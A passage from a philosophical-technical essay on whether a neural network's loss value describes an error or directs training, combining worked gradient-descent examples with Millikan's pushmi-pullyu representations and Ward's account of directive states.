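# Whether a loss value describes an error or prescribes a target

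## What is a loss value, and what is being asked about it?

A loss value is a number that a computer calculates while training a neural network. It measures how far the network's output is from the output marked correct in the training data, and training changes the network so that later values tend to be lower. Engineers monitor the loss to see whether training is working.

A loss value also raises a question about representation, the relation in which one thing is about another. It could describe how things are, as a weather report does, or set out what someone is to do, as an order does. It could also do both or neither. The answer matters to the claim, made by some people, that an AI training process has a goal because it explicitly calculates a loss.

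### How supervised training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output. In supervised training, engineers pair each input with an output they count as correct, called the label.

A typical case is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes its training step by step. The training program draws an image from the training set and feeds it to the network, which assigns a probability to each category. The program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights. Over many images, these adjustments make the correct category more likely to get the highest probability.

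Labels can be numbers as well as category names. In an example from University of Cambridge lecture notes, the task is to find an object, such as a bear, in a photograph, and the label is four numbers: two for the centre of a box around the bear, one for its width and one for its height. People also don't have to write every label by hand. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and the correct word is already in the text. Butlin considers this very similar to supervised learning because the feedback still specifies the correct output for the preceding input.

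The loss function is a rule that assigns a number to a model's outputs, usually by comparing them with labels. The loss value is the number this rule returns on one occasion. A common rule takes the residual, the signed difference between the output and the label, squares it and halves the result. Squaring removes the sign, so an output that is too high by 4 gets the same loss as one that is too low by 4. It also penalises large misses heavily, because doubling the miss quadruples the loss.

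*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defined a network's total error as half the squared difference between its actual and "desired" outputs, summed over every output unit and every training case.

A minimal example has one weight, w, and one training case. The model multiplies its input by w. The input is 2, the label is 6, and w starts at 1.

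- Output = w × input = 1 × 2 = 2
- Residual = output − label = 2 − 6 = −4
- Loss value = ½ × residual² = ½ × 16 = 8

The loss value is 8, but the program still has to work out how to change w, so it calculates the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. This model has one weight, so the gradient has one entry, which is the product of two rates. The loss changes with the output at a rate equal to the residual, −4. The half is in the loss function to cancel the 2 that comes from differentiating the square. The output changes with w at a rate equal to the input, 2. The gradient is therefore −4 × 2 = −8.

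A small change in w confirms the figure. If w rises from 1 to 1.01, the output becomes 2.02 and the loss falls from 8 to about 7.92. That drop of about 0.08 is eight times the rise in w. The gradient is negative because the loss falls as w rises.

The last piece is the update rule, the procedure that changes the weights. The simplest version multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The model now gives 3.6 for the input 2, and the loss is 2.88. Repeating the procedure produces these figures:

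| Updates so far | w | Output | Residual | Loss value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 8 | −8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 2.88 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | −1.44 | 1.04 | −2.88 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | −0.86 | 0.37 | −1.73 |

Each update closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance between w and 3. At w = 3 the output would equal the label, so the residual, loss and gradient would all be zero.

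The procedure does not always lower the loss. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, gives the guarantee only for sufficiently small steps. With a step size of 0.6, the first update in the example would move w from 1 to 5.8. The output would rise to 11.6, well past the label, and the loss would increase to 15.68.

Practical networks have far more weights, often billions, and the gradient contains a rate for each of them. Back-propagation, which Rumelhart and colleagues described, finds these rates one layer at a time, working back from the output. Training also combines many cases. Rumelhart and colleagues added up the gradients from all their cases before changing any weight, though they noted that one could also change the weights after each case. The University of Cambridge notes average the loss over the whole dataset. They also reverse the difference, writing it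 as label minus prediction, which would make the residual in the example +4. This is only a convention, because the loss stays at 8 and the gradient at −8.

### Two uses of a grocery list

A grocery list is a standard illustration in philosophy of the difference between describing and directing. The example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), and Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) retells it briefly. Someone can use the list as a shopping list, which sets out what to buy, or as an inventory, which records what someone has bought. The words may be identical in the two cases.

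The difference appears when the list and the grocery bag disagree, for example when the list includes butter and the bag contains margarine. The mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, but in the list if it is an inventory. In Anscombe's original, the person who writes the inventory is a detective following the shopper around town. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), Michael Thompson writes that the detective corrects a mismatch by changing the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

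Millikan calls the inventory descriptive and the shopping list directive. Descriptive content represents how things are and can be true or false, while directive content represents what is to be done and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. A directive's satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that would fulfil it, which for the shopping list is a bag with butter in it. Millikan's main proposal is that some signals, which she calls pushmi-pullyu representations, describe and direct at the same time.

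Her examples are animal signals, human thoughts and sentences. She does not discuss the loss values of neural networks, and few published works discuss them in these terms, so most of what can be said here comes from applying her distinction. In the running example, the output is 2 and the label is 6. The program responds to the mismatch by changing the weight, which changes the output, and it leaves the label alone. In that respect the label resembles an item on a shopping list. But the program also calculates a loss of 8, which has no obvious counterpart in the grocery story. The nearest thing might be a note recording how badly the bag and the list disagree. The status of such a note is much less clear than that of the list. It could describe the mismatch, direct someone to remove it, or do both.

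### From a calculated loss to a goal

An old problem with attributing goals to machines is that it is too easy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can interpret any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. On this reading, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill. Separating meaningful goals from these trivial ones requires some further principle.

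An explicitly calculated loss looks like a good candidate for that principle. A training program calculates how far the network's output is from the label, whereas nothing in the rock calculates its distance from the bottom of the hill. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use a similar contrast in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where they count a system as an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the searching was done by the person who designed it. Learning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible weights and improve them with respect to an objective. Hubinger and colleagues also link optimizing for something with pursuing a goal, which they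 distinguish from merely having a purpose supplied by someone else's optimization.

Put together, these points suggest an argument:

1. A training process explicitly calculates a loss.
2. The loss represents what the process is to achieve.
3. The process changes the network in ways that bring this about.
4. A process that represents what it is to achieve, and works to bring it about, has a goal.

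In the example, the loss value of 8 measures how far off the output is, on a scale set by the loss function. The second step of the argument works only if the 8 also represents what training is to bring about. Hubinger and colleagues do not show that it does, because their test concerns an objective function, the rule for scoring, and leaves open what any one score represents.

The fourth step is also open to dispute. Butlin distinguishes having a function from having a goal. A heart's function is to pump blood, which it can do well or badly, but it does not pursue goals. Butlin argues that image classifiers such as AlexNet are like the heart in this respect. He also holds that forms of learning have their own functions, so a training process could have a function without having a goal in his sense. Researchers have not agreed on a definition that would settle the matter. *Math for AI safety*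 (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the field's unmet needs. It suggests that the two may require different mathematics, since beliefs are judged by what is true and goals by what is good.

The goal in question is that of the training process, the repeated cycle of output, comparison and update. The engineers who set up the training have goals in the ordinary sense. The finished network is a separate case because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, its outputs no longer depend on the training objective once training ends.

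### Four things that "the loss" can mean

The argument is appealing partly because people use "the loss" loosely. In conversation and in textbooks, the term can refer to any of four things.

- The loss function is a rule. In the example it is "square the residual and halve it". It works for any output and any label, and contains no 6 until the training data supply one.
- The loss value is what the rule returns on one occasion: 8 before the first update and 2.88 after it.
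- The label is the 6 that goes into the comparison. With the input and the label in place, the rule becomes a curve, 2(w − 3)², whose lowest point is at w = 3. People who say that "the loss" specifies the right answer often have this filled-in version in mind.
- The gradient is the −8 that the program derives from the curve at w = 1. Unlike the loss value, it has a sign, and so indicates which way to move the weight.

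A statement can be true of one of these and false of another. "Training minimises the loss" is about the function, because the program searches for weights at which the function returns a low number. It cannot be about the value 8, which is a fixed number. Manning's *What is deep learning?*, a publisher's overview of a textbook chapter, describes the loss score as a feedback signal for adjusting the weights. That wording suggests the value, but the update in the example used the gradient. Which quantities an update needs is a question about the mechanics of training.

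Textbook language also mixes measurement with what engineers want. The teaching page *Understanding how DL works (2)* gives "objective function" as another name for the loss function, which it explains as a distance score between the network's predictions and the "true target (what you wanted the network to output)". Rumelhart and colleagues' phrase "desired output" also refers to what an engineer wants. Such wording is good evidence of what the people who build networks intend, but weak evidence of what the number 8 represents, because they would have the same intentions whatever it represented.

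### The possible answers

One possible answer is that a loss value only describes an error. The 8 would give the size of a mismatch, as a thermometer reading gives a temperature, and the rest of the training process would determine what happens next. Anyone who argues from the loss to a goal would then have to locate that goal somewhere other than in the number.

A second answer is that the value is both a description of the mismatch and an instruction to the training process to reduce it. The 8 would then be one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. This answer would help the argument most, provided that the instruction has a definite satisfaction condition.

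The number might also have no content of its own. A calculation produces many intermediate figures, and nobody supposes that each of them describes or prescribes anything. In the example, the 16 before the halving is one such figure, and the 8 might be another.

The remaining possibility is that training does involve content, but that the content belongs to the labels, or to the labels, loss function and update rule together. On this view, something in training may represent what the network is to produce, but the loss value does not.

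## What makes a signal a description, an instruction, or both?

Choosing between these answers requires an account of how signals get their content. A grocery list is an easy case because its writer intends to use it in a particular way. The 8 is harder because the engineers' intentions do not settle its content, and it is unclear whether a training program intends anything. Millikan's theory is a form of teleosemantics, which derives a signal's content from the functions of the things that make and use it. The theory covers bee dances and rabbit thumps as well as sentences, so one can also try applying it to a number inside a computer.

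### Functions, and how a signal can be wrong

The theory starts with the proper function of a kind of thing, which is what earlier members of the kind did that explains why the kind persisted. The eyeblink reflex, for example, exists because it kept foreign matter out of eyes. Millikan points out that the reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it helps. A thing can therefore have a function it seldom performs.

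The idea also applies to language. Speakers reuse words and sentence patterns because of their effects on hearers, and hearers keep responding in the usual way because doing so benefits them often enough. Words therefore have proper functions too, although people pass them on mainly by copying one another.

The definition refers to the past because, as Millikan argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, definitions without a historical element deal poorly with things that cannot perform their functions. A malformed heart cannot pump, but pumping is still its function, because earlier hearts pumped and that kept hearts in existence.

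History thus provides functional norms, which a thing can fail to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories use these norms to explain the norms that apply to content, and they regard the functional norms as descriptive. On this view, someone who says that a heart is supposed to pump is reporting a fact about hearts, not giving the heart an order. This distinction is easy to lose when discussing directive content, but a signal can be supposed to have some effect without being an instruction to anyone.

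A signal's content depends on two mechanisms, a producer that makes the signal and a consumer that responds to it. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* gives the example of beavers, which splash the water with their tails when danger approaches. The producer is the mechanism in one beaver that makes the splash, and the consumers are the mechanisms in other beavers that respond by fleeing or hiding. Fleeing wastes time and energy when there is no danger, so an explanation of why the response helped earlier beavers has to mention danger. This is why the splash represents danger.

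Teleosemanticists call this a Normal explanation, with a capital N, because it concerns the conditions under which something performed its function in the past, even if those conditions are rare. For example, the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for a sperm to perform its function, although most sperm never meet one. Artiga adds that the theory relies on the least detailed Normal explanation. A complete one would have to mention that gravity stayed constant, and nobody thinks a beaver's splash represents gravity.

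This account allows for misrepresentation. Suppose a beaver mistakes a floating branch for a predator and splashes. The other beavers hide, but the condition that made hiding worthwhile in the past is absent, so the splash is false. A theory on which signals mean whatever causes them has trouble explaining this error, because it implies that the splash meant a branch.

A signal can also have a function without ever having occurred before. Mechanisms in a chameleon's skin match its colour to its surroundings, which hides it from predators. Millikan holds that each colouring, even a new one, has the function of hiding the chameleon. She extends this to inner states that may be unique, such as someone's desire to climb Mount Everest backwards. By the same reasoning, a loss value of 2.88 could have a function even if no program had returned that number before, provided the mechanism behind it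 had the right sort of history.

### Millikan's two definitions

Millikan holds that a directive's proper function is to guide the mechanisms that use it to produce its satisfaction condition. A blueprint is directive because it shows builders what to build. Desires are directive too, even though most may never be fulfilled and some, such as the desire to square the circle, never could be. Their function depends on what happens when the systems that form desires and act on them work in the way that explains those systems' survival.

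Millikan defines descriptive content differently, without mentioning a function of the signal. A description's truth condition is what must hold for the consumer's response to it to succeed in the normal way. Her example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. She might use the belief to keep dry, or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. If the umbrella is not in the closet, either use will succeed only by luck.

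A signal's directive content is what its consumer is supposed to bring about, and its descriptive content is what must be true for the consumer's activity to succeed. Both depend on the consumer, so knowing what caused a signal, or what it correlates with, is not enough to determine what it represents.

Millikan also concludes that "there is no such thing as content without mood or attitude." Mood is the grammatical difference between "You are closing the door" and "Close the door". On her account, a signal's content depends on its function from the start. Philosophers abstract a neutral content, something like *you closing the door*, from the two sentences afterwards, she argues, so the speaker does not begin with that content and add a description or a command to it.

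This means we cannot establish what the loss value of 8 is about before asking whether it describes or directs. It also allows the descriptive and directive contents of a pushmi-pullyu representation to differ.

### The hen's food call

A hen that finds food calls to its chicks, and the chicks come and eat. Millikan assumes that natural selection favoured the call only for this effect. The call's function is then to bring the chicks to the food, so the call is directive, with a content something like "come here now and eat". It is also descriptive, with a content something like "here's food now", because coming to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food there. If the hen calls by mistake and the chicks run to bare ground, the description is false. If there is food and the chicks ignore the call, the description is true but the directive is unsatisfied.

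Millikan denies that the hen's food call is simply a statement and a command joined by "and", because of how the chick processes it. To use a pure description, a creature would have to form the belief that there is food over there, retrieve a desire to eat, combine the two and act on the conclusion, which philosophers call practical inference. Millikan thinks it reasonable to assume that chicks don't do this. The call leads straight to movement, and the movement varies with the location of the food: "where the hen finds food, there the chick will go".

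This is why she considers pushmi-pullyu representations more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives. An animal can use information about where food is only if it can combine it with a goal, and it can use a goal only if it can combine it with facts about how to reach it. It therefore needs some capacity for practical inference before it can benefit from either pure form. With that capacity, it can also do things that the chick's response to the call does not require, such as storing a fact it has no immediate use for or keeping a goal it does not yet know how to pursue.

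The two contents of the hen's call differ, but in some cases they are the same. Millikan suggests that a human intention both directs an action and describes that action as part of the person's future, so that the person can make other plans around it. She argues that if the brain already represents what someone is going to do, evolving a separate belief with the same content would waste space.

Some sentences have more than two conditions of truth or satisfaction. Suppose the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", but the members go on to debate three more motions. On Millikan's account, one truth condition is met, because the right person said the words at the right time and thereby adjourned the meeting. A second truth condition fails, because the sentence also creates an expectation that proceedings will end, and they don't. The directive that they should end is also not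 satisfied. If these conditions aren't separated, people are inclined to call the sentence both true and false.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues that word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which neural networks represent words, are pushmi-pullyu representations. On Mallory's analysis, their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. This conclusion does not automatically extend to loss values, because embeddings are a product of training, while loss values are used during it. But Mallory's analysis shows that the theory can be applied in detail to an artificial system.

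### Does the theory make every representation both?

Millikan wants to leave room for pure cases. Some human beliefs only describe, and some desires only direct. Artiga argues that her theory cannot deliver this. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A representation always stands between a producer and a consumer that have the right functions.
2. Some condition must appear in the explanation of how the consumer performed its function. The representation describes that condition, so every representation has descriptive content.
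3. The producer helps the consumer by getting it to do something, so every representation is supposed to have some effect on its consumer.
4. A representation directs its consumer to produce whatever effect it is supposed to have. Every representation therefore has directive content as well.

On this argument, all representations are necessarily pushmi-pullyu representations, because this follows from the definition of a representation. Artiga thinks this removes the main reason for believing in them, which was that they might explain how pure directives and pure descriptions developed from a common ancestor. They cannot explain that if pure forms are impossible. A teleosemanticist could then just as well adopt what Artiga calls the Simple Account, on which simple signals such as the hen's call only describe.

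One reply is that only signals with an automatic response are directive. Artiga quotes David Papineau, another teleosemanticist, as holding that a state loses its imperative content once it is no longer devoted to specific behaviour. Artiga counters by imagining beavers that respond to a splash in different ways, some by hiding and others by running, attacking the predator, guarding the burrow or stopping to think. The splash still represents a predator, because all of these responses were useful only when a predator was around. But to conclude this, one has to identify the responses that matter, so the splash still has a set of effects it is supposed to have, which is all that step 3 requires.

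Artiga thinks it doesn't help either to stipulate that only "basic" representations are of the mixed kind. Teleosemantics is meant to describe objective facts about content, so its defenders would need to find a real property that separates basic representations from the rest and explains why their content differs. This is harder because they usually see a continuum from the internal states of bacteria to human beliefs. Millikan also counts some quite sophisticated sentences as pushmi-pullyu representations, including "We don't eat peas with our fingers".

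Millikan replied in a comment, which her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) dates to 2023. She maintains that the argument rests on misunderstandings of her position and omits central features of her theory that are incompatible with its conclusion. Bauer, another philosopher, defends the notion differently, arguing that its purpose is to explain how organisms adapt their behaviour to changing surroundings without inference, and that this purpose does not depend on any particular theory of content. On this view, any conflict between the notion and Millikan's theory counts against the theory.

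On Bauer's defence, however, pushmi-pullyu representations help to explain primitive systems but have little or no role in the signalling of complex animals or in human thought and language. Even the hen's call is then a doubtful example. Bauer also considers them borderline representations at best, because they work without inference. The defence does provide a useful way to tell them apart from conjunctions. If an organism can detach the descriptive part of a signal and use it alone as a premise, the signal is a conjunction.

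The weak point in Artiga's argument is step 4. Millikan's definition requires a directive to guide its users towards *its own satisfaction condition*, and a signal can have an effect it is supposed to have without doing that. Fetching the umbrella does not satisfy the umbrella belief, and someone who stays indoors has left no instruction unfulfilled, even if the belief is supposed to have a definite set of effects that helps to fix what it is about. Desires allow a similar answer. A desire to eat leads to a meal only if there is food somewhere, but it does not adapt the person's movements to where the food is, which a belief has to do. Millikan also requires changes in a signal to correspond to changes in what it represents, a condition that Artiga's formal definitions do not include.

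So the hen's call can both describe and instruct without every belief also containing an instruction. But Artiga's argument does show that directive content requires more than a consumer that is supposed to respond. Otherwise it would be everywhere, and we would learn nothing from finding it. A number is therefore not an instruction just because a training program responds to it.

### How tightly the signal fixes the act

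The theory of signalling games makes the idea that automatic responses go with instructions more exact. In such a game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, traces the idea to David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). A signal has imperative content when the receiver always responds to it in the same way. If the receiver "deliberates", acting differently in different situations, the signal has indicative content. Ward lists Simon Huttegger, Kevin Zollman, and Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein among the philosophers who link directive content to a tight connection with behaviour. Martínez and Klein use this approach to argue that pain signals are mostly imperative.

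A made-up game with two states and two acts shows how the test works. A watcher upstream sees whether a river is high or low, each of which happens on half of all days, and raises a red or green flag. A gatekeeper downstream sees the flag and opens or closes a sluice gate. Both players score 1 if the gate is open when the river is high or closed when it is low, and 0 otherwise. If the flag carried no information, they could average only 0.5. If the watcher raises red for high water and green for low, and the gatekeeper opens on red and closes on green, they score 1 every time. They would do equally well if both swapped the colours.

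In this basic version, whenever a red flag is shown, the river is high and the gate will open. As with the hen's call, there is no more reason to take the flag to mean "the river is high" than "open the gate". That changes if one of the players starts to consider something else.

Suppose a repair crew works below the gate on a quarter of days, chosen independently of the water level, and opening the gate would endanger them. The gatekeeper can see the crew and keeps the gate closed on those days. The water is still high whenever the flag is red, but the gate now opens on only 75 per cent of red-flag days. The flag has become more like a report, which the gatekeeper combines with other information before deciding whether to open the gate.

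Suppose instead that there is no crew, but farmers downstream need water on half of the days when the river is low. The watcher knows this and raises the red flag on those days as well. The gatekeeper always opens on red. Red flags go up on 75 per cent of days, and the river is high on 50 per cent, so a red flag now means a two-thirds chance of high water. It still means the gate will open. The watcher is deciding when the gate opens, and the flag has become more like an order.

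| Who considers something else | Chance of high water, given red | Chance the gate opens, given red | Content of the red flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 100% | 100% | Report and order |
| Gatekeeper | 100% | 75% | Mostly report |
| Watcher | 67% | 100% | Mostly order |

The test is attractive because it makes being directive a matter of degree, and because we can apply it by counting how often each act follows each signal. But many ordinary causes also pass it. A light switch determines what the lamp will do more closely than most orders determine what people will do, but few would conclude that moving the switch represents anything.

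### Why Price and Ward require flexibility

Ward's answer to this problem seems at first to be the opposite of the signalling test. It builds on a challenge from William Ramsey, who asked in 2007 what job an internal state must do in a system to count as a representation. Ramsey worried that scientists too readily call internal states representations. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but nobody would say that it has the job of representing them.

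Ward points out that philosophers have discussed this challenge almost entirely in relation to descriptions, and extends it to directive states, meaning any states that shape what a system does. Ward calls a state a trigger if it merely causes a specific behaviour reliably. When a motor neuron in the spine fires, a muscle contracts, but on Ward's view the firing does not represent the command "contract". Ward takes another example from the philosopher Carolyn Price. The heart's contractions cause the blood to distribute oxygen, but it would be odd to say that the heart tells the blood to do so.

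Price's own proposal, in *Functions in Mind* (2001), is that directive content should help to explain why a behaviour was appropriate by identifying the goal it served. On one reading, Price requires that the consumer select the movements the system makes, and that those movements serve different functions on different occasions. A person can raise an arm to greet a friend or to block the sun, so we have to know which goal the person represented to understand the movement. The movement of the blood always serves the same function, so a represented goal would add nothing to the explanation.

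Ward objects that these conditions ignore what goes on inside the system. A bacterium uses its flagellum, a whip-like tail, to escape danger, find food and move towards light. The same movement serves different functions, but the mechanism behind it could be too simple to represent any of them. Price may also require that different internal states prompt the movement on different occasions, which would meet this objection. But Ward thinks the conditions would still wrongly exclude some systems with a single purpose. An animal might have an inner state that always guides it back to its birthplace, whether it has to swim or fly. Ward sees no reason to deny that such a state represents a goal.

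On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it can contribute to one outcome through different behaviours. Ward's main example is a state of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, that leads a monkey to grasp an object. The movements vary with the object's shape and the hand's starting position, but the result is the same. At a higher level, someone who intends to get a missing ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Saying that these states represent their outcomes explains why the outcomes occur so dependably even though the behaviour varies. A motor neuron has only one way to contract its muscle, so a causal explanation is enough without treating its activity as a representation.

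The flexibility only has to be possible, so a brain state that has always produced the same grasp still qualifies if it would have produced a different one after the loss of a finger. The state must also make a *specific* contribution, meaning roughly that fine changes in it lead to fine changes in the outcome. States of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced contribute to throwing a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they contribute in much the same way to many other actions.

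One of Ward's negative examples, the Watt governor, corrects errors in the speed of a steam engine. Its spinning arms rise as the engine speeds up, and a linkage connects them to the steam valve. Ward denies that the angle of the arms is a directive representation of the valve's position, because the angle can move the valve in only one way. A signal can therefore be part of a mechanism that corrects deviations without being a directive representation.

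Ward acknowledges a difficulty with the account, which is that whether a state can act through different behaviours depends on how finely one divides behaviour. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different behaviours, the heart has several ways to circulate blood and would count as representing. Ward considers two replies. The relevant distinctions might depend on what researchers are trying to explain, in which case a state could be a representation for some purposes and not for others. Or two behaviours might count as different only if the consumer treats them differently, but this idea still needs working out and could turn out to be circular. Neither reply is complete, and the difficulty is likely to be acute for computer programs, whose operations one can describe at many levels.

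### How the two tests fit together

The signalling-game test and Ward's test conflict if taken literally. In signalling games, a signal is directive when it fixes the receiver's behaviour, but Ward considers a state that fixes behaviour merely a trigger. Ward reconciles the two tests in two ways.

Philosophers who work on signalling games assume that a signal is a representation and ask how much of its content is directive, whereas Ward asks what makes it a representation. Tight coupling cannot be the answer, because then every heartbeat would count as a command.

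Ward also suggests that signalling theorists could treat the signal as coupled to an outcome, whatever bodily movements produce it. The gatekeeper who always opens the gate on red might use an electric motor on most days and a hand crank when the power fails. The flag determines that the gate will open, but not how. On this reading, the flag passes both tests. Ward's condition can be restated in Millikan's terms by requiring that the state have the *function* of bringing about the outcome. According to Ward, bee dances also pass, because a bee has to fly differently in different winds to reach the same place.

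The reconciliation leaves a disagreement about the simplest signals. Artiga quotes Millikan extending pushmi-pullyu signals to chemical messengers in animals' bodies, which she says have content "in the sort of way zero is a number". Ward would presumably class many of these messengers as triggers, and accepts that the account denies content to many states that neuroscientists now think have it. An experiment is unlikely to settle this, because Millikan and Ward could agree on everything a messenger does and still disagree about whether to call it a representation. Anyone classifying a simple signal should therefore state which standard they are using.

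The following questions put these standards in a form that one can apply to any signal:

- **Function:** What did earlier signals of this kind do that explains why the kind persisted, and which mechanisms produce and consume them?
- **Description:** What must be the case for the consumer's response to succeed in the normal way?
- **Direction:** Does the signal have the function of guiding its consumer to produce a particular state of affairs, and if so, which one?
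- **Separation:** Does the signal lead straight to a response, or can the consumer detach the description and combine it with other goals?
- **Coupling:** How far does the signal alone fix what the consumer does?
- **Flexibility:** Could the same signal lead to the same outcome through different behaviours?

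## Which parts of training use the loss value?

On Millikan's theory, a signal's content depends on the mechanism that consumes it, so the loss of 8 in the running example can describe or direct something only if a mechanism consumes it. The update rule changes the weight soon after the program calculates the loss, but it uses the gradient, which is usually calculated without the 8. Other procedures in and around training do use loss values, in different ways.

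### Back-propagation starts from 1

Software libraries calculate gradients by automatic differentiation, which splits a calculation into elementary steps and combines their rates of change. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes the version used in training, which includes back-propagation as a special case. The program first runs the calculation forwards, from the input to the loss, and stores intermediate results. It then works backwards from the loss, multiplying rates of change.

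The backward phase begins with the rate at which the loss changes with itself, which is always 1. In the running example, where w is 1, the input is 2 and the label is 6, it goes as follows:

| Backward step | Stored value it needs | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the loss | None | 1 |
| Go back through squaring and halving | Residual, −4 | −4 |
| Go back through subtracting the label | None | −4 |
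| Go back through multiplying the input by w | Input, 2 | −8 |

The loss value does not appear in this table. The slope of ½ × residual² is the residual itself, so the program needs only the residual of −4 and doesn't use the loss value of 8.

Library documentation confirms this. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, a programmer starts the backward phase by calling backward() on the loss. PyTorch's *Automatic Differentiation with torch.autograd* (2021) explains that this is essentially the same as calling backward() with the number 1.0. That starting number is the same whether the loss is 8 or 8,000. JAX, another library, has a function that returns both the loss value and a second function, which carries gradients backwards. One example in JAX's documentation uses the returned value only to determine how many ones to start with.

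As an exception, the backward phase would use the loss value if the loss function ended with an exponential. According to PyTorch, the library stores the input when it squares a number, but stores the result when it takes an exponential, because the slope of eˣ is eˣ. That stored result would be the loss value. If the function then added 100, the loss would be 100 higher, but the backward phase would still use the stored result.

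### Cross-entropy gives the same result

Classifiers and language models usually train with a different loss function, cross-entropy. The network gives each category a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct category. Written in terms of the scores, this is:

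loss = ln(sum of the exponentials of all scores) − score of the correct category

The gradient at the outputs is the rate at which the loss changes with each score. The first term changes with a category's score at a rate equal to that category's exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the category's probability. The second term contributes −1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. If the label is written as 1 for the correct category and 0 elsewhere, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the label. This difference plays the same role as the residual did for squared error.

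Suppose a network, given a photograph of a cat, assigns probabilities of 0.2 to cat, 0.5 to dog and 0.3 to horse. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the gradient with respect to the three scores is −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The program could work out the 0.2 from the 1.61, but not the other two probabilities. Swapping the dog and horse probabilities would leave the loss at 1.61, but the update would then lower the horse score more than the dog score.

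Gradients further back in the network do not use the loss value either. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives the gradient for the last layer of weights in a language model. It is the sum of the differences between probability and label, each multiplied by the activations that fed into the layer.

Some training programs explicitly separate the loss value from the gradient calculation. In *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) train image classifiers entirely with integer arithmetic, so they have to specify every calculation. They list the loss as "used only for logging" and start the backward phase from the probabilities minus the label, divided by the number of images in the batch. Removing the loss calculation would not change the trained network. *Liger Kernel* (2024), a set of routines for training language models,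 calculates the gradient during the forward phase to save memory.

Rounding can make the loss zero while some gradients are not. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three categories whose scores are 9, −9 and −9, where the first is correct. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard code returns exactly 0 because adding such a small number to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives 1. The gradient for the correct category also rounds to 0, while the gradients for the other two stay slightly above 0. Training therefore continues at a loss of zero, sometimes with bad results. In one of the paper's experiments, this error led to a sudden jump in the weights that cut test accuracy from 61 to 23 per cent. With corrected code, accuracy rose to 85 per cent.

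### Different losses, same update

Two changes to the running example show how loosely the loss value and the update are connected. One adds 100 to the loss function, and the other starts the weight at 5 instead of 1. The table below also includes the loss function multiplied by 10, for comparison. The step size is 0.1 throughout.

| Case | w | Loss value | Gradient | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
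| Original | 1 | 8 | −8 | 1.8 |
| 100 added to the loss | 1 | 108 | −8 | 1.8 |
| Weight starts at 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 4.2 |
| Loss multiplied by 10 | 1 | 80 | −80 | 9 |

Adding 100 to the loss does not change any update, because a constant has a slope of zero. The loss values would be 108, 102.88, 101.04 and so on, but the weights would be the same at every step as before.

When w = 5, the output is 10 and the residual is +4, so the loss is again 8. But the weight now has to decrease, whereas at w = 1 it had to increase. The loss value alone therefore doesn't determine which correction to make.

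The slope of the loss function determines the step, whatever the loss value. Multiplying a loss of 8 by 10 gives 80 and makes the slope ten times as steep, so the step is ten times as large. Adding 100 instead gives a higher loss, 108, but leaves the slope and the step unchanged. Dividing the learning rate by 10 would cancel the effect of the multiplication.

### Does the value matter indirectly?

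One reply is that the loss value must matter to the update, because the update uses the gradient of the loss function. A different loss function would usually produce a different gradient.

This is true, but it makes the update depend on the loss function, not on the value. The gradient at w = 1 describes how the loss *would* change if w changed slightly. Back-propagation gets this from the formula, without calculating the loss at any nearby weight. The value and the gradient at w = 1 don't determine each other. Many different curves pass through a loss of 8 at that point, some rising and some falling, and the added constant changes the value without changing the gradient.

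Training tends to lower the loss, which helps explain why engineers chose the update rule, but this does not mean that the rule uses the loss value. A process can lower a quantity without responding to it. For example, a walker in thick fog who always steps downhill loses altitude, even without an altimeter.

The reply does, however, identify a way that loss values affect training through people. Engineers look at these values to see whether a procedure lowers the loss, and they keep or abandon procedures partly on that basis.

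### Training by comparing losses

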